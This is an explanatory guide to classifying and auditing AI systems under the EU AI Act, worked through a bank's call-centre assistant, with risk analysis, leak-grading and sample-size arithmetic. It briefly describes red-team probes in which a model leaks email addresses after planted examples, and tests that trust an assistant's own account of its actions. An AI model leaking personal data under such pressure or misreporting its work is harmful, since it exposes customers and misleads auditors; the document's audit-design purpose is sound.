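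Under Article 25, a company takes on those duties if it makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. Data Protection Report applies this to employers who use general-purpose tools to sift CVs, and to those who build an agent to do it. The employer would then have to document and assess the system much as a software vendor would, without having seen how the tool's maker trained it.

But Article 25 applies in this way only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. If its maker advertised it for recruitment, or offered it for every purpose without consistently excluding recruitment, the Commission would treat sifting CVs as part of the chatbot's original purpose. The maker would then be the provider and the employer only a deployer, so the employer may have fewer duties than if the maker had consistently excluded recruitment.

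An ordinary office chatbot may fall between these cases if its maker neither promotes CV sifting nor clearly forbids it. The law firm's reading would make the employer a provider, while the Commission's draft could treat the chatbot's maker as the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

Under the July amendments, the original provider must now give a new provider enough technical documentation to assess the system, information about its known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. An original provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk does not have to do this. An employer who ignores such an exclusion can therefore end up with a provider's full duties and no right under this rule to the original provider's help. Employers would be wise to read the chatbot's terms before using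 it on any applications.

### What follows from the class

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security. It also needs a *quality management system* (set procedures for developing and checking its products) and a plan for monitoring the system after launch. Before selling the system, the provider must complete the conformity assessment, declare that the system complies, attach the CE mark and, for many systems, enter it in an EU database. Deployers have lighter duties, such as telling people that AI is involved in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

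An outside body is involved in only some of these assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as identifying people at a distance | An outside body in some cases | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as ranking CVs | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as gas appliances and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
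| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product law requires | As each product law adopts AI requirements; 2 August 2028 for machinery |

The company that sells the CV ranker therefore judges its own work, while the boiler goes through the procedure for gas appliances. There are practical reasons for this, since a faulty boiler can kill and Europe already has outside bodies that know how to examine one. But a boiler's owner will probably notice if it stops working, whereas a rejected applicant usually can't tell that a ranking was unfair, so the case for an outside check on hiring software is stronger than the law's division suggests.

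#### Late standards and later dates

The rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement.

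The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

That first standard covers the provider's procedures, so it is more relevant to a governance audit than to a product test. It will help a vendor show that it has a process for handling complaints about its CV ranker, but it does not specify how many wrong rankings are too many.

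The delay also limits manufacturers' options. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by an outside body if they follow product standards. Under the July amendments, manufacturers of high-risk AI can do this only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Until those exist, manufacturers cannot use this option.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could launch a CV ranker in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

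### Checking the provider's own classification

The provider decides whether its system is high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must register the system and document its purpose, why it is on the list, which condition applies and why it does not profile anyone. The July amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information the provider must enter. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

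Those records exist only when a provider accepts that its system is on the list. If a vendor describes its product as "talent insights" and decides that it has nothing to do with selecting applicants, the vendor does not have to register an exemption. An authority could still discover the product through a complaint or an inspection, but the vendor's mistake would be harder to find than a wrongly claimed exemption, which is registered.

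Authorities can examine a system, require its provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules. The deterrent effect depends on the authorities, and the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting them up as another reason for postponing the rules. The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, now supervises many systems where the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. A national authority will usually supervise an employer that becomes a provider by using somebody else's chatbot.

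To test how a CV parser has been classified, an auditor could compare the vendor's written assessment with its website and sales presentations, then run some CVs through the software to see whether it returns anything besides reformatted text, such as a score or a suggested order. The auditor could then check which other programs use the parser's output, because a score that no recruiter sees could still determine who gets an interview if a ranking tool uses it. Deployers can do part of this themselves, and the Commission encourages them to look up a supplier's exemption in the database before they buy.

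### How many systems should be high-risk?

One argument for keeping the high-risk class small is the burden of compliance, which the European Parliament and Council acknowledged had proved greater than they expected. If all software used in recruitment were high-risk, software that schedules interviews would need the same kinds of evidence as software that rejects applicants. Small companies would find this hardest. A short, closed list also lets most providers work out whether their systems are high-risk without hiring a lawyer, and lets authorities concentrate on systems that can do serious damage.

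However, the Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risks. A tool with a minor task can also affect very many people. If the parser that drops work histories is popular, its mistakes will recur at hundreds of employers, and the applicants had no say in choosing it. The list contains only uses that lawmakers have thought of, so harmful new uses will tend to appear before anyone adds them.

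Both arguments depend on the class being nearly all or nothing. A parser doesn't need everything in Chapter III of the Act, but it would benefit from one inexpensive test that checks the fields it extracts against a few hundred CVs in different layouts. Under the present rules, its vendor faces either the full set of duties or little more than a written assessment and a database entry. Canada's four levels let a government add precautions gradually. The EU's sharper boundary makes a small class easier to justify, because any mildly risky system placed in the class would take on nearly all of the duties.

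An employer that wants to know how often an exempt parser loses someone's work history will have to pay for a test itself or ask the vendor for results.

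## Fixing the intended use and listing what could go wrong

Before measuring how often a CV parser loses a work history, an auditor has to decide which CVs it should be able to read, whether the recruiter's table is part of the system, and how a blank field affects an applicant's chances. An auditor who gets these decisions wrong can miss the failure that matters, even with careful tests.

Suppose a bank gives its call-centre staff an AI assistant. During a call, the assistant transcribes the conversation, searches the bank's policy documents and shows the employee a suggested answer. Afterwards, it drafts a note for the customer's record. Internal call-centre support was one of the six uses that finance experts described to Choong and colleagues.

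### Drawing the boundary

The easiest test would be to type banking questions into the language model and mark its answers. But what happens to a customer depends on all of these parts:

- the speech-recognition software that produces the transcript
- the language model and the standing instructions, or prompt, that the bank gives it
- the policy documents and the software that searches them
- the tools through which the assistant opens customer records and writes notes
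- the screen where the employee reads the suggestion
- the employee, who decides what to tell the customer

A model that reads documents perfectly will still suggest the wrong fee if the search returns last year's price list. A correct suggestion doesn't help the customer if it appears after the employee has answered.

Most of the evaluations in a review of current practice examined the model in isolation, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, notes that the EU AI Act calls for audits but offers little guidance on where in a system they should take place or who should be involved.

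Companies may not have a description of the whole system to give an auditor. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. At the bank, an auditor could follow a single call from the first ring to the saved note and list every program and person involved. The auditor should also list what stays outside the boundary and what the audit assumes about each item. For example, the ledger that holds account balances may be outside, with the assumption that its balances are correct.

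The analysis should include the person who acts on the output. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for new ways an automated radiotherapy planning tool could fail. The three failures their experts scored as riskiest all concerned who was responsible for checking the plans. In the top-scoring one, staff skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them, a failure that testing the software alone could not reveal.

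### A purpose that a tester can apply

For testing, the provider's description of the purpose has to be precise enough for a tester to decide which cases the assistant should handle. "Helping staff give customers better service" is too vague, because a tester could not tell from it whether the assistant should handle a call about inheritance tax. Under EU law, the description also affects the risk class.

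*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), which is about making work done with AI reliable enough for others to use, lists the minimum contents of a statement of scope. They are the purpose, the main assumptions, the intended users, the major exclusions and the main reason those exclusions matter. The bank's version might read:

> The assistant supports trained call-centre employees on calls in English from personal customers. It suggests answers about fees, cards, payments and current accounts from the bank's current policy documents, and drafts a note of the whole call, which the employee checks before saving. It does not suggest answers about mortgages, investments or tax, where a mistake could cost a customer far more, and it does not decide refunds, complaints or credit. It assumes that the employee has confirmed who the caller is.

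The bank can test the wording of its intended-use statement before it tests the assistant. Two people could separately sort 50 recorded calls into those the statement covers and those it does not. If they disagree about a call in which a customer asks about an overdraft and then about her mortgage, the statement needs another sentence, perhaps saying that the assistant should answer the first question and refer the second to a mortgage adviser.

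The bank may have to narrow its statement of intended use after testing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines a standard for auditing the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. These audits are meant partly to establish the range of samples on which a laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably, so that nobody relies on it for other samples, but the standard permits audits that don't achieve this. Similarly, if the bank has tested calls about cards but not calls about international payments, it should remove international payments from the statement until it has tested those calls too.

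### The NIST and Carnegie Mellon worksheet

Choong and colleagues wanted evaluations to be easier to compare, which requires knowing what situation each one tested. They designed a one-page worksheet with six elements and tried it on experts in health care, online content moderation and intelligence analysis before they turned to finance. They then met their 17 finance experts in groups of two to four from the same organisation, usually for an hour, after sending them the worksheet in advance. The experts' organisations included some of the five largest US financial institutions. For the invented bank, the completed worksheet could look like this:

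| Element | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Use case | Generative AI that suggests answers and drafts notes, to shorten calls without increasing wrong answers |
| Sector | Financial services, retail banking |
| Users | Direct: call-centre employees. Indirect: callers, joint account holders, staff who later read the notes |
| Intended outcomes | Correct answers on the first call and a complete record of what the customer said |
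| Expected impacts | Positive: shorter waits, less typing. Negative: wrong fees, disclosed account details, missing complaints |
| Performance indicators and metrics | Share of suggestions that match current policy, share of notes with no important omission, length of calls |

Several experts wanted a separate element for risks and how to reduce them. The researchers left it out because the worksheet already covers risks under expected impacts, and reducing them is part of an organisation's wider risk management. But the experts' request was reasonable, because a tester who reads "wrong fees" knows what to worry about but not which part of the system might cause it.

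#### From six uses to 107 scenarios

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand the experts' six uses into scenarios. The model first wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario, based on the name of the use, the sector and the impacts the experts had mentioned. It then added users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, using a NIST list of generative AI risks to keep the coverage consistent. Finally, it wrote a short story of somebody using the system and an objective for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

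The researchers reviewed the output after every stage and adjusted their prompts, and two of them manually checked all the scenarios. Checking early is sensible because a title describing an unrealistic situation would otherwise lead to an unrealistic story. They ended with 107 scenarios, including 19 about internal call centres. The call-centre scenarios include searching the bank's internal knowledge base, verifying a caller's identity, deciding when to pass a problem to a specialist, and identifying products to sell during a call.

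The human reviewers were supposed to confirm that every scenario was distinct, but two of the published ones describe the same job, deciding when a transaction is suspicious enough to report to the authorities. The researchers also wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but they have not yet formally tested it with experts. In the printed rubric, the questions meant to assess the quality of the red-teaming objective just repeat those about the title and description, so none of them cover the objective.

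Choong and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They took their risk categories mainly from one NIST document, and they used the model to generate the benefits and risks before people checked them. They consulted experts from large organisations, some of whom said smaller institutions may depend more on vendors. Some effects are hard to trace, such as whether a report of suspicious activity ever helped the police. The scenarios are preparation for later evaluations, so there is no evidence yet that they would uncover faults a shorter list would miss.

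### Tracing a failure to the customer

Safety engineers have used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), one of their oldest methods for working out how a failure leads to harm, on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. A team lists everything the system has to do and how each function could fail. For each failure, it records the effect, the cause and any control that might catch it. The team then rates the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000.

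One function of the bank's assistant is finding the right policy document. Suppose the bank raised its overdraft fee last month, but somebody added the new price list without deleting the old one. The search returns the old list, the assistant suggests the old fee, and the employee reads it out to a customer. She goes overdrawn and pays more than she expected. The bank could stop the error, or an auditor could test for it, at each step in this *harm pathway*.

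A second pathway starts with a speech recognition error. A customer reports a lost card and gives a new mobile number, but the transcript drops a digit. The assistant copies the number into the note and the employee saves it unchecked. That night the bank's fraud team notices a suspicious payment and cannot reach the customer.

Errors like this happen in real call centres. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 employees at a Chinese power company's call centre. One employee had to enter phone numbers by hand because the assistant broke them up, and another said it often failed on strong accents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar trouble with names, order numbers and email addresses in telecom and retail calls.

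How much these errors matter depends on what they affect. In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025), which had only eight participants, software transcribed 9.6% of words wrongly for non-native speakers and 6.4% for native speakers. Yet the language model that extracted survey answers from the transcripts did slightly better for the non-native speakers. An auditor who measured only transcription would have reported a disadvantage that did not carry through to the answers. However, *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, found that systems which transcribed key details more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but not a missing digit, so the bank should test phone and account numbers separately from ordinary speech.

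In the third pathway, a caller impersonates a real customer. The assistant picks up the customer's name from the transcript and opens the record, which shows the customer's address and recent payments before the employee has finished the security questions. The employee takes the open record as a sign that the caller has passed, and reads out details that help her get into the account.

FMEA could easily miss this pathway, because every part of the software has worked as designed. *System theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is better suited to it. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each action, they ask what would happen if somebody left it out, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. Here the assistant opens the record too early. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that they valued this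 attention to people and their surroundings, but STPA was less familiar and looked harder to introduce.

In the fourth pathway, a customer spends 25 minutes talking about a blocked payment and then mentions that she has lost her job and can't make her next loan repayment. The transcript stops after 15 minutes, so the note covers only the blocked payment. Nobody refers her to the team that arranges smaller repayments, and she falls into arrears. An employee told Qin and colleagues that the power company's system might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes of calls longer than half an hour.

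The auditor can now turn each pathway into a claim that a test could show to be false:

| Harm pathway | Claim to test |
|---|---|
| Old price list | When the document collection holds an old and a current version of a policy, the assistant's suggestion follows the current one |
| Wrong phone number | For callers with each accent common among the bank's customers, the saved note contains the right number or marks it as uncertain |
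| Caller who is not the customer | Until the employee records a passed identity check, the screen shows no account details, whatever the caller says |
| Lost request for help | On calls of up to an hour, the saved note includes every complaint or mention of money trouble that a trained reviewer hears in the recording |

"The assistant is accurate" is too vague a claim, because it leaves out which calls it covers and what the assistant is compared with. The bank still has to decide how many failures it can accept. For the identity check it might accept none, while for the notes it could compare the assistant with employees who write their own.

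The bank may object that its employees would notice an old fee. The auditor can test this claim by planting wrong suggestions in practice calls and counting how many the employees read out.

### The trouble with risk scores

Suppose the bank's team rates the old price list 4 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 5 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 140. It rates the impostor 9, 2 and 7, for a product of 126. The team would then deal with a wrong fee before an account break-in.

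The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows that multiplying ranks produces odd results. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. Raising the first rating by one point adds 64 to the score when the ratings are 3, 8 and 8, but only 24 when they are 8, 3 and 8. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses these scores for radiotherapy checks, warns that a higher score does not reliably mean a higher risk, particularly for severe but rare failures, and the impostor is one of these.

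The detection rating causes further confusion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether a hazard is less severe just because somebody can detect it. Teams also need to agree on which end of the scale is bad, because a high rating normally means that a failure is hard to detect, but Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. Anyone who followed that description would give easily noticed failures a higher priority. The bank would do better to discuss the three ratings separately and test every severe pathway whatever its total.

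A more serious weakness is that teams leave failures out. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Each team also listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The bank should therefore compare its pathways with its complaints, corrected notes and repeat calls.

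Even that will not complete the list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that traditional methods for calculating risk assume people can identify most failures in advance, which limits their direct use on AI. The bank needs a way for employees to report new failures after launch and someone to add them to the list.

The analysis is short by audit standards, but busy organisations may still skip it. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced FMEA at a Finnish children's hospital department. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight, each in two to four hours of meetings, but dropped seven because participants had no time.

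Language models can speed up the brainstorming. In Nair and colleagues' study, four models suggested 190 possible failures. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were too vague, implausible or irrelevant, and kept 79 that earlier expert analyses had missed. The models were much worse at scoring failures, giving an average risk priority number of 110 compared with the experts' 36. The bank could reasonably ask a model for ideas, but its staff should write their own list first, because people who start from a finished list may check only what is on it.

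### How the list goes wrong

Each entry in the bank's risk list should name a part of the system and who it could harm. If the team copied its risks from a general framework, the list would have generic entries for bias, privacy and invented content, and a tester still wouldn't know which calls to listen to.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large online platforms affect people's fundamental rights, has assessors record who each part of a platform affects, directly or indirectly, and whether those people are in a vulnerable position. At the bank, a general entry for "customers" would hide the fact that speech recognition puts customers with speech impairments at particular risk, and that the draft notes matter most to customers in financial difficulty.

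Teams often list what could go wrong without involving the people the system affects. At the Finnish hospital, every team was made up of staff, with no patients or parents. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) warns that evaluations designed without affected communities may measure the researchers' assumptions instead of people's experience. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that this happens because the right people are usually outside the team, and it takes time to find them and explain the project. The bank could start with customers who have complained about calls and with debt advisers who hear from people in arrears.

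Teams also tend to assume that everybody will use the system as the bank intends. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) covers system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse under one heading. Misuse need not be malicious. In Nair and colleagues' study, one of the ten highest-scoring failures was that staff who are not cancer doctors approve prescriptions.

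A bank employee who has had good answers about cards will probably ask about mortgages. A manager may start using the call notes to rank employees, and Choong and colleagues' call-centre scenarios already include analysing staff performance. The bank can either block such a use or add it to the intended use, reclassify the system and test the new use. Forbidding it in the manual is unlikely to be enough.

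### Deciding what not to test

No bank has the budget to test everything, and the money tends to go to the harms that are easiest to measure. At the National Academies workshop, Weidinger argued for giving priority to risks that could affect vulnerable people or large groups, however hard they are to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research thought that some information about an important risk was far better than none. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability. According to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, advocates who asked why were told that discrimination against disabled people would be too hard to measure.

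There are better reasons for leaving something out. The bank might skip calls in Spanish because it switches the assistant off for them, as long as the auditor confirms that the switch works. It might skip spelling mistakes in the notes because they rarely hurt anybody. If it has too few recordings of callers with speech impairments to run a test, the risk remains, so the bank should restrict the use instead. For example, employees could type those callers' details by hand until the bank has enough recordings.

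*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines when a test result still holds in a new setting. It recommends this kind of narrower permission, with a record of what remains uncertain, and cautions that a completed form proves nothing if the evidence behind it is poor.

An auditor's entry for the untested callers should give the reason, the restriction, the person who accepted it and the event that would reopen the question, such as a new version of the speech-recognition software. It should be in the same list as the tested pathways so that readers can see the gap. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do something similar in their taxonomy, which lists three ways personal data can leak, although Eticas had designed tests for only two. The third, in which one client's data reaches another client of the same system, stays in the list with its test left blank.

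Written reasons also let other people disagree. Nair and colleagues dropped a suggested failure only if the whole team agreed, and they published examples of what they dropped. One, dropped as too vague or implausible, was that staff might hesitate to raise concerns or ask questions. Since the three highest-scoring failures were all about staff leaving checks to somebody else, a hospital that uses the tool might want to put it back on the list.

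## Choosing measures, thresholds and sample sizes

On impostors, the bank claims that the screen shows no account details until the employee records a passed identity check. Testing this claim requires deciding what counts as a failure, how many calls to run, and how many failures are too many.

Suppose testers pose as impostors in 200 practice calls to a bank's phone assistant, and in 12 of them it reveals account details before completing its identity check. The assistant fails in 6% of impostor calls, but such failures would be a tiny share of all the bank's calls because few callers are impostors. The 6% figure is more useful to customers because it measures how well the check protects them against impostors. The smaller figure could fall if fewer impostors called, even if the assistant got worse.

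Testers also need to check directly for the event that causes the harm. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) warns that a test of a customer-support system may reward a completed refund without checking whether the caller controlled the account or whether the ledger changed. The bank's testers should therefore record what appeared on the employee's screen instead of relying on the assistant's description of what it did.

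### From a leak to a grade

An auditor then has to turn the failure rate into a verdict. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how Eticas does this for one risk, the leaking of personal data. Their example uses published results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark, so it illustrates the grading but doesn't show how current models behave.

A *probe* is a procedure for provoking the failure. Here, the probes tested whether the model would leak an email address under three levels of pressure. The *metric* is the disclosure rate, the share of trials in which the model's output included the address. The auditor uses a table to convert each rate to a *severity band* from 0 to 5, then assigns a *grade* from A to E based on the worst severity.

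| Pressure on the model | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---:|---:|
| A request with no examples | 0% | 1 |
| One planted example of a model revealing personal data | 51% | 4 |
| Three planted examples | 84% | 5 |

The worst severity is 5, so the model gets an E. Eticas adds the label "systemic" because two of the three results reached severity 3 or higher.

The average disclosure rate of 45% doesn't describe the model's behavior under any of the three conditions. It obscures the most useful finding, that the model refused every plain request but disclosed data after a single example. The average also depends on how many easy probes the auditor includes. Seven more plain requests with no leaks would lower it to 13.5% without making the model safer. For the same reason, Eticas calculates the rate separately for each type of personal data, so that good results on one type can't hide leaks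 of another.

Grading on the worst result can make a system look worse than it is, because that result may be partly bad luck. Suppose an auditor runs ten probes of 20 trials each on a system that leaks 10% of the time under every probe. There is about a 76% chance that at least one probe will show a leak rate of 20% or more. Auditors should fix the number of probes in advance and repeat the worst one with fresh trials before grading it.

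The bands are the most arbitrary part of the chain. Severity 5 starts at 60% for data that somebody has put into the model's context and at 30% for data that the model memorised in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by arguing that people who type in personal data have some idea that it is exposed, while people whose details were in the training data have none. That supports a stricter band for memorised data, but it doesn't explain why the line is at 30% and not 20% or 40%. Eticas calls the bands a "first-pass calibration" that it will refine.

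Sampling error makes the boundaries even less meaningful. Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't report the number of trials. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval around 51% would run from about 41% to 61%, which reaches into the severity 5 band.

Eticas allows leaks in a regulated setting to be rated high severity whatever the leak rate, because even one may be too many. The bank would need this exception for its identity check.

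### How many cases to test

Suppose the bank runs the assistant through *n* calls and it never suggests an out-of-date fee. It may still fail occasionally. If it fails in a share *p* of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can find the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, and then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. Rearranged to give the number of clean calls needed for a confidence level *C*, the formula is:

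*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 clean calls. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean calls is roughly 3/*n*. After 100 clean calls, the bank can rule out only rates above about 3%.

A single failure raises the requirement considerably:

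| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Calls needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Before they start, the testers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan for 2,995 calls, see one failure and carry on to 4,742, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

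A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 calls is ten times better than the bank requires, but it would still fail at least once in 2,995 calls about a quarter of the time. If the bank ran 6,294 calls and allowed two failures, the test would protect equally well against a bad assistant and would reject this good one less than 3% of the time.

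When failures are common, testers usually want to measure a rate instead of ruling one out. Suppose 100 test calls include a mention of money trouble, and the assistant's note records it in 85 of them. The assistant's sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 91%. If the bank required at least 80%, this test would not show that the assistant meets the requirement, because the interval extends below 80%. With about 250 such calls and the same 85%, the interval would start at about 80%.

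If one call in 20 mentions money trouble, somebody has to go through about 5,000 recordings to collect 250 such calls. A keyword search would be quicker, but it would mostly find calls where customers say plainly that they can't pay, which the assistant probably handles best.

#### Subgroups

An overall figure can hide a group that the assistant serves badly. Suppose 12 of the 100 callers have a strong regional accent, and the note is right for 10 of them, or 83%. The interval runs from about 55% to 95%, so the assistant might work as well for these callers as for everyone else, or it might fail nearly half of them.

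To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% in one group and 75% in another, the bank needs about 250 relevant calls from each. Few test sets include that many calls for every accent, age group and disability, let alone for combinations of them. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the assistant served 20 groups equally well and the bank tested each at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would appear to differ. It makes sense to choose the groups most at risk before the test, collect extra calls from them, and treat unexpected differences in other groups as reasons to gather more data.

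#### Cases that resemble each other

This arithmetic assumes independent cases. Suppose the bank has 60 recorded calls and asks a language model to write 50 variations of each. The resulting 3,000 calls would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if they were independent, but if the assistant handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle most of the others from the same recording correctly too.

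Survey statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 50 variations and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 3,000 calls are equivalent to about 280 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out only rates above about 1%. The bank won't know *ρ* in advance, so the cautious choice is to treat the 60 recordings as the sample size. Running the same call 50 times still helps measure how much the assistant's answers vary, but it doesn't add callers.

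### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

The testers who posed as impostors got through in 12 of 200 calls, but this 6% rate doesn't predict how often real impostors will succeed. Testers who are trying to break a system pick the approaches most likely to work, and after a week's practice they might succeed in 40 of 200 calls with no change to the assistant. Palia and colleagues note that the failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attacker's knowledge, skill, strategy and number of attempts. Likewise, the 84% in the Eticas example is the rate with three planted examples, and it doesn't measure how often a company's own users will see a leak.

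To estimate frequency, an auditor needs a defined population of calls, a fair way of sampling them, an adjustment for cases that resemble each other, and some idea of how often the dangerous situation arises. If the bank takes 2 million calls a year and one in 10,000 comes from an impostor, it faces 200 attempts. At a 6% success rate, 12 would succeed. Both rates are uncertain because the bank doesn't detect every impostor and criminals learn from each other.

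A test designed to find failures is still valuable, because one verified break-in is reason enough to fix the screen, however rare break-ins are. If the testers fail to get in, they have learned only that the attacks they tried didn't work. The bank needs a random sample of ordinary calls, to estimate how often notes and suggestions are wrong, and a determined search for serious failures. It should report the two results separately, because a single failure rate for 200 impostor calls and 3,000 ordinary ones would depend mostly on the mix.

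### Rare failures and driverless cars

Some serious failures are too rare to measure before launch. Road deaths are the best-studied example. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for clean results to driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

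No fleet is likely to be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also considered fleets that do have fatal crashes. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate is safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the rate were only 5% lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes.

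#### What the miles show

The required mileage now looks more attainable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to the 275 million needed with no deaths, but Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August, none of which investigators judged to be Waymo's fault. With three deaths, a fleet would need about 710 million miles to meet the same standard.

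The rate Kalra and Paddock used implies about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. The comparison is rough because their rate covers all American roads, including freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful statistical test.

Researchers can learn more from events that happen more often. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, about 3 instead of an expected 58. It counts deaths and serious injuries together because a car that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if only serious injuries were counted.

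*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large difference between Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and those of human drivers in the same areas. Over about 50 million driverless miles, there were 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Detecting a gap this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. These results make it more likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, but they don't prove it, because the ratio of minor to fatal crashes may differ between software and people.

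The IIHS results also show how small subgroups can mislead. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was too small to conclude that the cars were dangerous there. Waymo's own figures now cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although the company measures a different kind of crash.

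Waymo also pools the miles driven by every software version, since splitting them would leave too few miles per version. The record therefore includes versions that may no longer be on the road and provides the least evidence about the newest release.

#### What counts as a crash

These comparisons depend heavily on which crashes are counted. Driverless car companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government during most of the study period, while people often don't report their own crashes. IIHS researchers read 736 reports and judged that only 22% described something a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting every report would have made driverless cars look much worse.

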